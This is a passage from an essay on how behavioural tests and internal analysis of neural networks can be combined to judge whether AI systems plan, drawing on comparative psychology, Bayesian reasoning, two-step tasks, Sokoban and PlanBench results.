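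The GPT-2 finding also suggests a behavioural test. A system that used only this rule would complete "Mary was thirsty. When Mary sat down, John gave a bottle of milk to" with "John". Anyone could try that sentence without examining the network's internals, but they would be much more likely to think of it once they knew the rule.

In another of Grzankowski's examples, two models that assess mortgage applications can't be told apart by their behaviour, because both turn down every Hispanic applicant. One responds to a financially irrelevant property that, by coincidence, every Hispanic applicant has and nobody else does. The other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it. Grzankowski says that the bank should shut down both, but that only the second implements racism.

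### Benchmarks and behaviourist psychology

Konigsberg thinks AI evaluation is repeating a mistake psychologists made. In 1913 John Watson argued that psychology should study only observable behaviour, and for roughly half a century many academic psychologists agreed. This made their experiments rigorous but left them unable to explain much of what they saw. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two, and the children said "wugs". They had never heard the word, so they couldn't have memorised its plural. To explain this, psychologists had to suppose that the children had an internal rule.

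Konigsberg argues that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, have the same limitation. A benchmark records a model's output but not the mechanism that produced it, and the same output could come from a mechanism that involves reasoning or from one that involves only memory.

This is correct for a single output. But a mechanism that explains a whole series of outputs has to belong to every one of the sets:

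M(o₁) ∩ M(o₂) ∩ … ∩ M(oₙ)

Each well-chosen test can narrow the set of mechanisms that could explain all the results. Berko ruled out memorised plurals this way, using only what the children said. Tests can never logically narrow the set to one mechanism, because Block's lookup table could pass any test of limited length, but we have other reasons to dismiss the table.

Konigsberg's own evidence supports this reply. He cites work in which researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and language models' scores fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. He says the researchers had to go beyond the behavioural framework to discover this. But they changed the questions and looked at the answers, which is a behavioural test in the sense used here. His argument is good against treating a benchmark score as proof of reasoning, but weaker against behavioural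 evidence in general, which he himself calls indispensable.

He also objects that developers train today's chatbots to give answers that human raters prefer, and raters prefer answers that seem thoughtful. A thoughtful manner is therefore weaker evidence of thought in a chatbot than in a system without that training.

Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, likewise argues that researchers should uncover the mechanisms behind AI systems' behaviour rather than use high scores to show that the systems are intelligent. He makes two complaints. First, models with high scores don't always do well at the real work that the benchmark is supposed to represent, though better behavioural tests could fix that. Second, people and machines may do equally well on a test by very different means, so a test of reasoning in people may not measure reasoning in a machine, however high the machine's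 score.

### Human-like output and human-like mechanisms

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more specific mistake, the "ascription fallacy". People commit it when they infer from an AI system's human-like output that it has human-like mechanisms, and then explain that output with theories about the human mind.

Their example is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well, and its developers regard it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues answer that the training rewarded Centaur for matching people, so we should expect a close match whatever its mechanism. They also tested other language models on one of the experiments, giving them retrieved information about its structure but no special training.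 These models fitted the human data about as well as Centaur did. This shows that a good fit is easy to get, though it doesn't show that Centaur works differently from a person.

We can avoid the fallacy without denying that a system plans. Da Pelo and colleagues remark that an aeroplane flies, though by quite different means from a bird. They are concerned with whether AI systems help to explain human cognition, which requires the mechanisms to be similar, but a system can plan without that similarity. Block imagines Martians who behave just as we do, but whose psychologists discover that Martians process information very differently from humans. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they aren't intelligent.

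### Which internal differences matter

Block therefore has to explain why the lookup machine's difference from us counts against it when the Martians' doesn't. He says that the machine's processing lacks "richness", which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and that he wishes he could say more. In his defence, we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one. But someone who has a network's weights and wants to know whether it is intelligent needs a better definition of intelligence. Block doubts that a single kind of processing underlies all intelligent behaviour, or even all the unintelligent imitations.

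Grzankowski's condition is more definite, but a system can meet it without planning. If the table agent in the ten-door maze had learned to use its record of the doors, that record would represent the doors by Dretske's standard, but the agent still wouldn't plan. Othello-GPT can predict legal moves from its encoded board without looking ahead.

Researchers have more to look for when they test for planning than when they test for intelligence. They can look for internal states that represent situations that haven't happened yet, check whether the network works out later situations from earlier ones, and change those states to see whether its choice changes too. It shouldn't matter whether the network searches forwards from the start or backwards from the goal, or whether people plan the same way.

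These criteria also help with another of Block's machines, which contains a description of your psychological mechanisms and calculates what you would do. Block suggests it isn't intelligent, but admits he hasn't made the full case. It would be harder to deny that the machine plans, because if you choose between two roads by comparing where they lead, the machine has to work through the same comparison to predict your choice.

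A harder case is an agent that searches every layout of a small maze overnight, stores the routes, and looks them up the next day. If only present processing counts, as Block's footnote about the cosmic accident suggests, the agent isn't planning when it looks up a route. But we would say that a general had planned his defence if he had worked out in advance how to answer every possible attack. Researchers who recorded the agent's activations only during the day would find a lookup table, and could wrongly conclude that the agent had never planned.

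## The case for combining both kinds of evidence

We don't have to decide whether planning is an inner process or a pattern of behaviour before asking how likely it is that an agent plans. On this third view, behavioural test results and findings about a network's internals each raise or lower that probability, but neither is conclusive on its own.

Turing's game takes no account of how a machine works. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro thinks this lets people ignore how a machine works when its behaviour is impressive, and bring it up when they want to deny that the machine is intelligent. He thinks we should always count both kinds of evidence. There is also a practical reason to combine them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes behavioural tests as essential for deciding which behaviours to investigate more closely, because examining a model's internals can take too many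 resources to do routinely.

### How psychologists infer a process from behaviour

Psychologists who study animals and babies can't ask them how they solved a problem, so they list the processes that could have produced the behaviour and look for a situation in which those processes would lead to different results. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommends this method for AI in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her 2025 lecture.

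Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. Some people suspected his trainer of cheating, but Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and a 1904 investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for a slight change of expression that told him when to stop. Pfungst worked this out without examining the horse's brain, but he had to think of the right rival explanation. Sending the trainer away had ruled out signals from the trainer, but not signals that every questioner gave unknowingly.

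Researchers can miss a rival explanation for years. In a 2007 study, babies watched a wooden circle with eyes try to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help. In 2012 another team noticed that the circle had bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, the babies preferred the shape that pushed it down, and when it bounced in both scenes they showed no preference. The first study's lead researcher replied that the new scenes had made the circle's goal harder to recognise. But in 2024 a repeat of the original study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

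A transfer test checks whether a subject can apply what it has learned to a new situation. Gilestro describes bumblebees that watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugary reward. When their turn came, they rolled the nearest ball, although the other bee had rolled a more distant one. This is evidence that they weren't simply copying its movements.

Mistakes can also be informative. GPT-4 made more errors when a task's correct answer was an unlikely piece of text than when an equivalent task had a likelier answer. The likelihood of the answer would not affect a system that only applied the task's rule, so the pattern suggests that GPT-4's training to predict text still influenced its answers.

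All these methods help to establish what psychologists call construct validity, which means that a test accurately measures the general ability it is meant to measure. Millière's complaint that models with high scores don't always do well at real work is about construct validity, and Mitchell thinks most AI benchmarks lack it. Her group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "outside". The models had to work out from examples how to change a coloured grid, and then state the rule. When they got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules used the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzle, though those numbers should have been irrelevant.

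Mitchell argues that the stated rules reflect how the models reached their answers, because the rules nearly always fitted the grids the models produced, even when those grids were wrong. But a model could produce a grid without using the rule and then find a rule to fit it, so the match is fairly weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Behavioural tests aimed at internal processes

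*Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024) turns this approach into a procedure. We start with the best theory of a capacity, work out which mental abilities the capacity requires, and find or design experiments that test for each one. If an AI system does as well as people on these experiments, that is evidence that it has the capacity.

Bonard applies this to communication. Suppose Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party, and Pauline answers, "He forgot his wallet." Adrien needs more than knowledge of English to understand that Joe didn't bring any. Bonard would test for the abilities Adrien uses, such as working out what other people believe and intend. For planning, the tests might check whether an agent takes account of a dead end before reaching it.

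Unlike Turing's game, these tests are meant to reveal inner processes, so Bonard has to deal with systems that pass in some other way. BERT, an early language model, matched people on a standard test of language understanding but did very badly when researchers changed the wording slightly, because it had relied on keywords. More varied tests can detect a shortcut like this, but not Block's lookup machine. Bonard answers that the tests should target the steps between input and output, and he is willing to count measurements of brains and artificial networks as behaviour, though here they count as mechanistic evidence. His answer to Block therefore works best if we combine the two kinds of evidence, and he says that combining his tests with other evidence is "certainly wiser" than using them alone.

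### Failing a test despite having the ability

Comparative psychologists also worry about underestimating their subjects. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* describes early studies which concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter hid a treat in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, but later research showed that they were tracking the container instead. Other tests now suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects. Language models' trouble with large sums has a similar explanation. They process text in chunks, so "100" may be a single unit, and they do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

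In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone asks when differences between human and machine behaviour reflect a deep difference in capacity and when they are only superficial. He answers using the distinction between competence and performance, and argues that a fair comparison has to allow for the machine's particular constraints. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a related definition by Harding and Sharadin, under which a model has a capability if, in appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries".

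It is hard to say which conditions are appropriate. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, approach this by describing three kinds of "auxiliary factor" that can make a competent model fail. They think researchers readily accept that a model can pass a test without having the ability being tested, but seldom consider that it might fail despite having it.

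One factor is an extra demand in the task, like the required answer format in the Maxi test. Researchers can test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Models often do worse when asked which sentence is better, because the question also requires an explicit judgement about grammar. Sometimes only the model faces the extra demand. In one study, people outperformed language models on complicated nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

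A model's answer can also depend on how much computation it can do first. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing as many times as researchers allow. They had it fill the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks".

The third is interference. A small network trained on a form of addition had developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with that method until the network lost them later in training. Similarly, a chess network can find a solution but play a different move.

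Careless appeals to auxiliary factors could excuse any failure. To blame one, we should have to show that removing it restores the performance, and that doing so doesn't amount to doing the task for the system. This affects how we treat written reasoning as evidence of planning. If a model solves a maze only when it can write out the steps, the writing may have given it room to use an ability it already had, or the model may be able to plan in writing but not in its activations. Its success is therefore evidence only that it can plan with written steps.

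Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same failure. In some analogy puzzles, "abc" changes to "abd" and the solver has to change another string in the same way. When Mitchell and a colleague rearranged the alphabet for these puzzles, GPT models did much worse, while people did about as well as before. Mitchell takes this as evidence that the models' analogical reasoning isn't robust. The researchers who first reported the models' success replied that the new puzzles require counting through the alphabet, which the models do badly without a tool. One way to test that reply would be to give the models a counting tool. Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside a model the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor, such as difficulty with counting, caused a failure.

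They also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which is much like the chauvinism Block illustrated with his Martians. They care whether a model's method is general, like a learned procedure for addition and unlike a table of memorised sums. The comparison would also be unfair if it exaggerated human methods, for example by defining planning as comparing every possible route, which few people do when they plan their way to work. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", and argues that AI researchers have given too little thought to how they choose and score the human side of a comparison.

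### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, which Palminteri and Wu apply to behaviour, can also combine the two kinds of evidence. For this it is easiest to use odds:

odds after a result = odds before × P(result | planner) / P(result | non-planner)

Suppose we initially think a maze agent is as likely to plan as not, so the odds are 1:1. It then passes a maze test that 90% of planners and 60% of non-planners would pass. All the numbers in this example are invented.

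1 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

The odds are now 1.5:1, or a 60% chance that the agent plans. Next, a researcher finds activations that seem to record the squares the agent is considering, and changes them to mark one square as a dead end. The agent then chooses a route that avoids that square. Suppose 80% of planners and 10% of non-planners would give this result.

1.5 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 12

The odds are now 12:1, a probability of about 92%. If the change had made no difference to the route, the odds would have been 1.5 × 0.2 / 0.9, or 1:3, a probability of 25%.

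The intervention counts for more here because its result would be rare in non-planners, not because it is internal. If 90% of planners but only 10% of non-planners would avoid a trap in a maze, seeing a system avoid it would be slightly stronger evidence than the intervention. And if we expected to decode a map of the walls from 95% of planners and 85% of non-planners, finding one would hardly change the odds.

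Repeating the maze test adds little. Suppose the 60% of non-planners who pass do so because they have a rule of thumb that works on mazes of this kind. They will pass the next nine tests too, as will the planners who passed the first, so the later tests don't distinguish the two groups and the odds stay at 1.5:1. Multiplying by 1.5 for each of ten passes would give odds of about 58:1, but that treats each test as a fresh chance for a non-planner to fail. Similarly, asking Clever Hans another hundred sums would have been pointless if the questioners still knew the answers. A second probe for the same map would also add little. Even multiplying 1.5 by 8 is correct only if the 80% and 10% apply to agents that have already passed the maze test.

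An auxiliary factor, such as a confusing test format, can make a failure much weaker evidence while leaving a pass as informative as before. With the original numbers, failing the maze test would reduce the odds from 1:1 to 1:4, because 10% of planners and 40% of non-planners fail. Now suppose that a confusing format makes half of the agents that would otherwise have passed fail, whether or not they plan. Then 45% of planners and 30% of non-planners pass. A pass still multiplies the odds by 1.5, but a failure reduces them only to about 0.8:1, or a 44% probability that the agent plans.

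### Where the likelihoods come from

The percentages are guesses, because nobody has a large collection of networks already sorted into planners and non-planners. Researchers can improve the guesses by building some agents known to search and others known to use tables or rules of thumb, then giving them all the same tests. This would help most with small networks, because a large language model may pass the tests using a method that none of these agents use.

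The conclusion depends on these guesses. If we expected the intervention result in 50% of planners and 25% of non-planners, the final odds in favour of planning would be 3:1 instead of 12:1.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, face this problem on a larger scale. They estimate how likely various systems are to be conscious, using 206 indicators that include both test performance and internal features. For most indicators, experts judge how likely a system is to have each one. The model then has to turn verbal judgements of the strength of evidence into numbers, with a basic ratio of 1.5 for weak support, 8 for strong support and 50 for overwhelming support. When the researchers used fewer categories, the evidence generally pointed the same way, but the largest effects became much smaller. They trust the direction and strength of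 the evidence, and the ranking of the systems, more than the final probabilities.

Varying the numbers doesn't help if we have left out the correct explanation. Before anyone noticed the bouncing circle, researchers could have calculated how strongly the babies' choices supported a liking for helpers over no preference, and the answer would have misled them. New controls are more useful than more precise arithmetic in such a case. An unexpected finding in a neural network's activations can suggest which controls to try.

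### Whether the priors decide the dispute

Another objection is that people who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about the conclusion because they began with different priors (the probabilities they assigned before seeing any evidence). Someone who started at odds of 1:99 instead of 1:1 would end the example at 12:99, which is about an 11% chance that the agent plans.

Low priors often reflect a reasonable worry that people see minds where there are none. According to *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024), some critics of AI go further and hold that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless we have a theoretical reason to think it is. For example, they might count behaviour as evidence that a system understands language only if the system has "symbol grounding", a connection between its words and the things they refer to.

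Rushing shows that this rule has an absurd consequence. Suppose that a system with grounding has an 80% chance of understanding language if it answers our questions well, and a 60% chance if it answers badly. Without grounding, the chances are 40% and 20%. The rule requires that, if we don't know whether a system has grounding, its answers make no difference to our overall estimate of the chance that it understands language. Suppose that estimate is 50%. If the system answers well, the estimate stays at 50% only if the chance that it has grounding is 25%, because 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. If it answers badly, the chance that it has grounding must be 75%, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. So we would have to treat bad answers as evidence of grounding. Rushing points out that a dustbin's failure to answer our questions would then make it more likely to have symbol grounding.

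He also rejects the milder rule that behaviour is only very weak evidence without a theoretical reason. He argues that this rule leads either to the same absurdity in most cases or to the conclusion that sophisticated behaviour is very common. That conclusion would be strange for animals or rocks, but it is reasonable for language models, given Palminteri and Wu's point about training on human text.

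So Rushing's argument defeats a general rule against behavioural evidence, but someone can still have a low prior for a particular system. He proposes assigning probabilities to the processes that might have produced the behaviour, and changing them when the behaviour is surprising. For the maze agent, the candidates include a search, a table of routes and a rule of thumb. People who disagree about how likely the agent is to be planning would then have to say how likely each of these is, given the agent's size and training, and experiments can help them estimate this. If an agent does something that a leading theory rules out for such a network, we should become less confident in the theory.

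This will bring people's views closer together as evidence accumulates, unless someone starts with a prior of zero, which no evidence can change. Gilestro suggests a way to find out whether a sceptic has done so. The sceptic should say in advance what result would change their mind, describe it as a test that someone could run, and accept the same result as evidence in a person or an animal. A sceptic about the maze agent might agree to accept that it plans if it avoids new traps and if editing its activations to mark a square as a dead end changes its route. Someone who believes that the agent plans should likewise say which results would count against that belief.

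## Can behaviour distinguish planning from habit and memory?

Psychologists were trying to tell planning from habit in rats long before anyone tried it with neural networks. One of their main methods is to make an animal stop wanting a reward, then see whether it still does what used to produce that reward. Suppose a rat has learned that the left lever delivers pellets of one flavour and the right lever pellets of another. Away from the levers, the experimenters pair the first flavour with illness. They then return the rat to the levers, which no longer deliver anything. A rat that works out what each lever leads to should now prefer the right one, but a rat that presses out of habit should press both equally, because pressing the left lever has never brought it anything it disliked.

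Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe this procedure, outcome devaluation, as the traditional gold standard. It uses two levers because illness might make a rat less keen to press anything, and it withholds the pellets so that the rat can't learn from them during the test. Animals tend to pass early in training, but after enough practice they can start to fail, as a driver on a day off may turn towards the office out of habit. A result therefore applies to an agent at one stage of its training, because the same agent may later do the same thing for a different reason.

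### The two-step task

Researchers also want tests that give them many choices to analyse. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed such a test, in which 17 people each played about 200 rounds for money. A round began with a choice between two symbols, which we can call A and B. A usually led to one screen (red, say) and B to another (blue), but 30% of the time each led to the other's screen. The player then chose between two options on that screen, each with its own chance of paying out. These chances drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

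Rounds with an unusual transition help distinguish planning from habit. Suppose a player chooses A, lands on blue and wins. A habit-driven player becomes more likely to choose A again, because that choice led to a win. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because blue now looks better and B usually leads there.

Suppose a planner estimates that each screen has a 50% chance of paying out, and the win raises its estimate for blue to 60%.

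value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner now favours B. A habit-driven agent ignores the screens and raises its estimate for A itself, from 0.5 to 0.6, so it favours A. The two agents should differ only after unusual transitions:

| Transition | Result | Planner tends to | Habit-driven agent tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Win | Repeat | Repeat |
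| Usual | No win | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual | Win | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual | No win | Repeat | Switch |

People used both habit and planning. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% on habit and 39% on planning. Brain scans showed that a signal in the ventral striatum also reflected both strategies, although the researchers had expected it to reflect habit alone.

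### Agents that imitate a planner

A player's winnings in this task don't show whether it plans or acts from habit. Akam and colleagues simulated both strategies and found that the planner won 55.7% of rounds and the habit-driven agent 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning brought no advantage. The evidence for planning must therefore come entirely from the pattern of repeated and switched choices.

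That pattern can mislead. Akam and colleagues simplified the task to give planning an advantage. Each screen had one option, and the usual transitions happened 80% of the time. One screen gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swapped. The planner now won 64.9% of rounds and the habit-driven agent 59.4%. But the habit-driven agent's choices also began to look like a planner's, although it still ignored the transitions. Its wins after usual transitions mostly came when it had chosen the better symbol. It mostly chose that symbol when it already strongly preferred it, so it would probably have repeated the choice anyway. A statistical correction removes this effect.

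The correction doesn't help distinguish two cleverer agents from a planner. One treats the last round as a cue and learns a fixed response to each kind of result, such as "after a win on blue, choose B" and "after no win on blue, choose A". These rules reproduce the planner's column in the table, though the agent never works out where A or B would lead. The other keeps an estimate of which screen is currently more likely to give a win and has learned which symbol to choose in each case. In the simplified task, both agents won more often than ordinary habit-driven ones, so long practice could lead an animal or network to adopt similar strategies.

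This matters for neural networks because they usually practise for a very long time. An early study by Wang and colleagues (2018) is often cited for the idea that an ordinary network with memory can learn to behave like a planner without a built-in model of its environment. But a network that shows the planner's pattern in a two-step task may have learned a few rules about which symbol to choose after which result. The pattern is good evidence that the network isn't relying on simple habit, but it only weakly rules out the use of such rules.

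Experimenters can make the rules fail by reversing the transitions from time to time. When A usually leads to blue, for example, "After a win on blue, choose B" is wrong. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task with unannounced reversals, while in the version in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, a cue signals each reversal. An agent could still learn a separate set of rules for each arrangement, for a total of eight rules instead of four. The cue makes this easier because it identifies which set to use. Without a cue, the agent would have to infer the arrangement from recent rounds, which a network with memory might also learn to do if its training included enough reversals.

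### Sokoban and the behavioural case for planning

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban using only reward. They gave it no model of how the boxes move and no search procedure, but let it run through its layers several times before each move.

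They chose to judge it by its behaviour. Many definitions of planning require explicit look-ahead, so they asked whether a network that had learned to copy a look-ahead planner almost perfectly would count as planning. They proposed instead that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when given more time to compute.

Guez and colleagues' network solved 99% of Sokoban levels it hadn't met in training. Three networks that earlier researchers had designed specially for planning solved 84%, 57% and 56%. Guez's network can't have memorised the solutions, because there are far too many levels. This is usually taken to show that it works out each level as it comes, but it could instead have learned a good rule of thumb. An ordinary image-processing network solved 92% of the same levels. If we assume that this ordinary network doesn't plan, solving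 a level multiplies the odds that a network plans by only 0.99/0.92, or about 1.08. If it does look ahead to some extent, solving a level is even weaker evidence. Success on levels chosen because ordinary networks fail them would be better evidence, and Guez and colleagues built harder sets by keeping levels that an earlier agent had failed.

Rules of thumb can also generalise surprisingly far. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had a language model write a scoring function for each of ten families of puzzles, including Sokoban. A simple program then moved to any next position with a better score, without looking further ahead. On virtually all the test puzzles, most of them much larger than the ones used to develop the functions, such a program could always find a better-scoring next position until it reached the goal. The functions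 themselves may do a lot of calculation, but a system that chose its moves this way would pass a test of generalisation without comparing whole routes.

Learning from little data is even weaker evidence, because it depends heavily on how well a network's design suits the task. The Sokoban network applies the same operations everywhere on the grid, so it can use what it learns about a box in one corner in the other three. On mazes of 32 by 32 squares, a network with a built-in planning procedure for grids solved 80% after a million steps of training, compared with 30% for the network of Guez and colleagues. But the network with the built-in procedure was among the worst on Sokoban. An agent might learn quickly because it has learned how boxes move and can work out the rest, or because its design makes a useful habit easy to find.

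The network solved considerably more levels when it had extra time at the start, before it made any move. This counts against both a lookup table and a simple habit, because a stored response is ready at once and shouldn't improve with time. But information crosses the network's grid gradually, so a few more passes may simply let the network take in the whole level, without any look-ahead.

Another possibility is that a Sokoban network holds several ways of playing and needs time to settle on the one that suits the level. Hanna and Corrado (2025) describe a similar case in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*. They define thinking as steps that change nothing outside the agent but lead it to act better. In their example, an agent in a corridor has one habit that takes it towards the goal and another that takes it away. It starts with the wrong habit, and early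 in training it learns to use a step to switch before it moves. This delay improves its result, although it never predicts where any move would lead. The comparison is loose because their agent chooses when to think, whereas Guez and colleagues imposed the extra time.

Together, these results are stronger evidence of planning than any one of them alone, because a rival explanation has to account for them all. Neither a lookup table nor a fixed habit can, but a process that improves a choice over several passes without looking ahead might. For this reason, researchers later examined the inside of a network of this kind.

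### PlanBench and renamed puzzles

The main worry with language models is that they may solve puzzles from memory, since their training data includes many worked examples. PlanBench, a benchmark by Valmeekam and colleagues (2023), includes Blocksworld puzzles, in which the task is to rearrange stacks of at most five blocks in total by moving one block at a time. Each puzzle is available as a formal description of the objects, the starting position, the goal, and what each action requires and changes.

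"Mystery" Blocksworld is a companion version of the same puzzle with different words. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes a similar set that consistently replaces the names with non-specific or deceptive words. For example, instead of unstacking one block from another, the model might have to "feast" one object from another. The same sequence of actions still solves the puzzle, and a conventional planning program does exactly as well as before because it doesn't use the names' meanings. Some early language models couldn't solve a single renamed puzzle, and several studies concluded that language models can't plan.

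The scores have changed a great deal since then. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new puzzles in eight families, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt at each puzzle, without tools, and a separate program checked its plan. For the renamed version, they replaced every name with a random string. For comparison, they gave conventional planners up to 30 minutes per puzzle, and the best of these was Scorpion Maidu.

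| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

On these results, language models can now solve puzzles of this kind, and their performance does not collapse when the names are removed. But they use far more computing power than Scorpion Maidu, and Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest plan.

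### What success and failure under renaming show

A model that fails only when the names are strange is relying on the names, but it may still be planning. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles with more and more of the names replaced. It solved 27 with the original names and 16 with all of them replaced. The extra failures came from actions it wrote incorrectly or that the rules didn't allow at that point. Its successes with the original names may have depended on familiar phrases, or it may have lost track of which nonsense word meant what, as most people would. In the second case, the names are an auxiliary factor, like a confusing answer format.

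Gemini 3.1 Pro's results provide some evidence for the second reading. It wrote much longer reasoning for the renamed puzzles, sometimes until it reached its limit. It might have solved some of the 14 puzzles it lost if the limit had been higher.

Success under renaming shows that a model doesn't depend on the words, but it may still recognise the puzzle. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified Sokoban, Blocksworld and two other families from their structure alone. It never identified the remaining four. If recognition kept its scores up, we would expect it to lose more in the families it didn't recognise. Based on the scores that Corrêa and colleagues give for each family, its total fell from 104 to 97 in the recognised families and from 141 to 134 in the others. These equal losses are fairly good evidence that memories of particular families don't explain its success,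 although seven puzzles is a small number and the model had only one attempt at each puzzle. In one family its score rose by four after renaming, so chance plays a part.

Even a new puzzle that a model doesn't recognise may not require planning. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building each stack from the bottom always works, and Gemini's reasoning shows that it often used this method. A valid plan with hundreds of steps shows that the model can follow the method and keep track of the blocks, which is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model compared different courses of action. The method was enough because the checker accepted any valid plan, but it would often fail if the model had to find the shortest one.

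Recipes don't work as well where a wrong move can't be undone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of the 45 Sokoban puzzles, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. But Gemini was also well behind on puzzles about a lift taking passengers to their floors, so irreversible moves can't explain the whole pattern.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, divide planning into smaller questions. They tested 11 models of up to 27 billion weights on 1,040 questions of eight kinds, then looked for the smallest number of underlying abilities that would account for the results. Two abilities fitted best. The first is working out, for a single step, which actions the rules allow and what they would change. The second is working out, for the puzzle as a whole, whether a situation is reachable and what every successful plan must pass through. Greater model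 size and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second.

In their statistical model, a weakness in one ability limits what the other can achieve, because the chance of a right answer is a product:

P(correct) = P(step ability is enough) × P(whole-puzzle ability is enough)

If the chances were 60% and 30%, for example, a model would get 18% of such questions right. Raising the first chance to 95% would increase the score only to 28.5%, and the score could not exceed 30% unless the second chance also rose.

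The distinction is useful because a model can write a valid plan by adding one permitted step at a time. The whole-puzzle questions come closer to testing look-ahead, but they also require more than planning does, because showing that a situation is unreachable means ruling out every route to it, while a planner needs to find only one that works. The models tested were also much smaller than the ones that scored best on full plans, and the larger models may not have the same weakness.

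Some recent systems that include language models certainly search, because their designers gave them a search program. In Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), *LeanPlan*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes a function that estimates the distance to the goal, and a standard search program uses it to find the shortest plan. The system solved 281 of 900 competition puzzles, compared with 221 for a leading conventional planner. As with Deep Blue, we know that the system searches because we know how people built it. Its score is evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can write a function that guides a search well, but provides little evidence about whether GPT-5.6 Sol searches when it works alone.

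### Which designs discriminate best

The best of these tests change what an action leads to, or how desirable its result is, without changing anything the agent has practised. Outcome devaluation, for example, works because the rat has had no chance to learn how to respond to a lever whose pellets have become repulsive. If experimenters devalued a flavour every day for a year, the rat could learn a rule for it. The two-step task is weaker in this respect because the informative situation comes up about 60 times in 200 rounds, and a network may see it millions of times in training.

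A combination of the two would be harder to imitate. Suppose we train a network on a two-step task in which A usually leads to red throughout training. Then, without letting the network choose or win anything, we show it repeatedly that A now leads to blue. After its next win on blue, a planner that has learned this change should choose A, while an agent following the rule "after a win on blue, choose B" should choose B. Only the first few choices would count, since a simple habit could adjust after that. A failure would be ambiguous, because a network trained only on fixed transitions may be unable to learn new ones just by watching.

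Outsiders seldom know what a large language model was trained on, so they need to test it on puzzles created after its training. Pereira and colleagues tested LeanPlan on three new families of puzzles that they had kept private. A strong test of a language model would use families like these, with meaningless names, a tempting first move that leads to a dead end, and credit only for the shortest plan. It would also exclude any puzzle that one of the most plausible rules of thumb can solve. Testing the model with and without room to write out steps would show whether its success depends on writing them, though not whether the written steps produce the answer.

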